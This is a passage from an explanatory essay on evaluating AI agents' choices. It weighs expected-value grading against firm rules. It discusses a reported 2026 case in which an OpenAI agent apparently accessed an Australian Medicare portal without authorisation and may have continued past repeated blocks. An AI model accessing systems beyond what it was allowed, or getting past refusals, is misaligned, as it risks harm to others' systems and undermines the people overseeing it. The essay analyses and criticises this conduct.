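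Albanese's two judgements are consistent. The harm was small partly because of what the server happened to contain and how it responded to the agent's instructions. Unless the agent knew both in advance, it took a risk with someone else's system to give a fuller answer about medical spending. It could instead have used the published statistics and reported what was missing.

The grade depends on exactly what the agent did, which was in dispute for a while. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported on September 25 that the portal's own code had directed visitors to a guest entrance that required no login. The files that the agent was said to have written might have been charts, which the portal created automatically whenever someone requested one. On this account, the agent may simply have followed the website's directions, and it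 would have done little or nothing wrong even though the harm would have been the same.

Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs at that point, so outsiders couldn't check. Three days later, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), saying that its models had accessed Australian government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". Together with the security team's description, this statement makes the innocent explanation unlikely. The logs would still matter for the grade because they could show whether the agent got around blocks that repeatedly refused its requests, as Albanese said it had. An agent that continues after several clear refusals has less excuse than one that meets no block.

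The run's result didn't alert anyone either. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by August 12, almost two months after it happened, following a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Australia now plans to make AI companies report "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with their intentions. Requiring companies to report conduct makes sense for the same reason as grading the missing backup in the 99 runs where nothing went wrong.

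### Where firm rules work better

The grading procedure would be hard to apply to the Medicare breach, because nobody has a good estimate of how often an intruding agent damages a government server. Even with a good estimate, the agent would have had no right to accept that risk on the government's behalf. A rule against getting around access controls avoids both problems, because the evaluator only has to establish whether the agent broke the rule.

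A firm rule can also be better when the evaluator can estimate the risks, but not reliably enough. Suppose that half of all databases have the risks in the backup example, and the other half are just as safe without a backup. Always making a backup wastes 0.02 tasks on each safe database. An agent that decides case by case can avoid that waste, but it loses 0.475 tasks each time it mistakes a risky database for a safe one. Even if it recognises every safe database, it does worse than the rule if it misjudges more than 0.02/0.475 ≈ 4% of the risky ones.

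The optimizer's curse strengthens the case for rules as agents consider more plans. An agent that compares 30 plans by estimated value will tend to choose one whose risks it has underestimated. A rule that excludes certain plans applies however high their estimated value is. A large penalty wouldn't have the same effect. If the penalty for damaging a server equaled the value of 1,000 tasks, an agent that put the chance of damage at one in a million would subtract only 0.001 of a task's value and probably go ahead.

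Developers already use limits of this kind. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, lists controlling side effects and "staying within bounds" among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI has since revised the document.

Rules can cause problems too, because they also apply in situations that nobody foresaw when writing them. If a server's disk is almost full, making a backup on it could crash the database it was supposed to protect. An agent in that position should ask someone with the authority to make an exception, and the evaluator should count asking as one of the options.

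Rules are therefore most useful for actions that are hard to undo, that need someone else's permission, or whose risks are too rare to measure. The evaluator can first check whether the agent broke a rule, then grade its choice among the permitted options by expected value. For everyday choices, such as which website to search or when to run a test, mistakes usually do little harm and results arrive quickly enough to correct the estimates. Firm rules for these choices would mostly slow the agent down.
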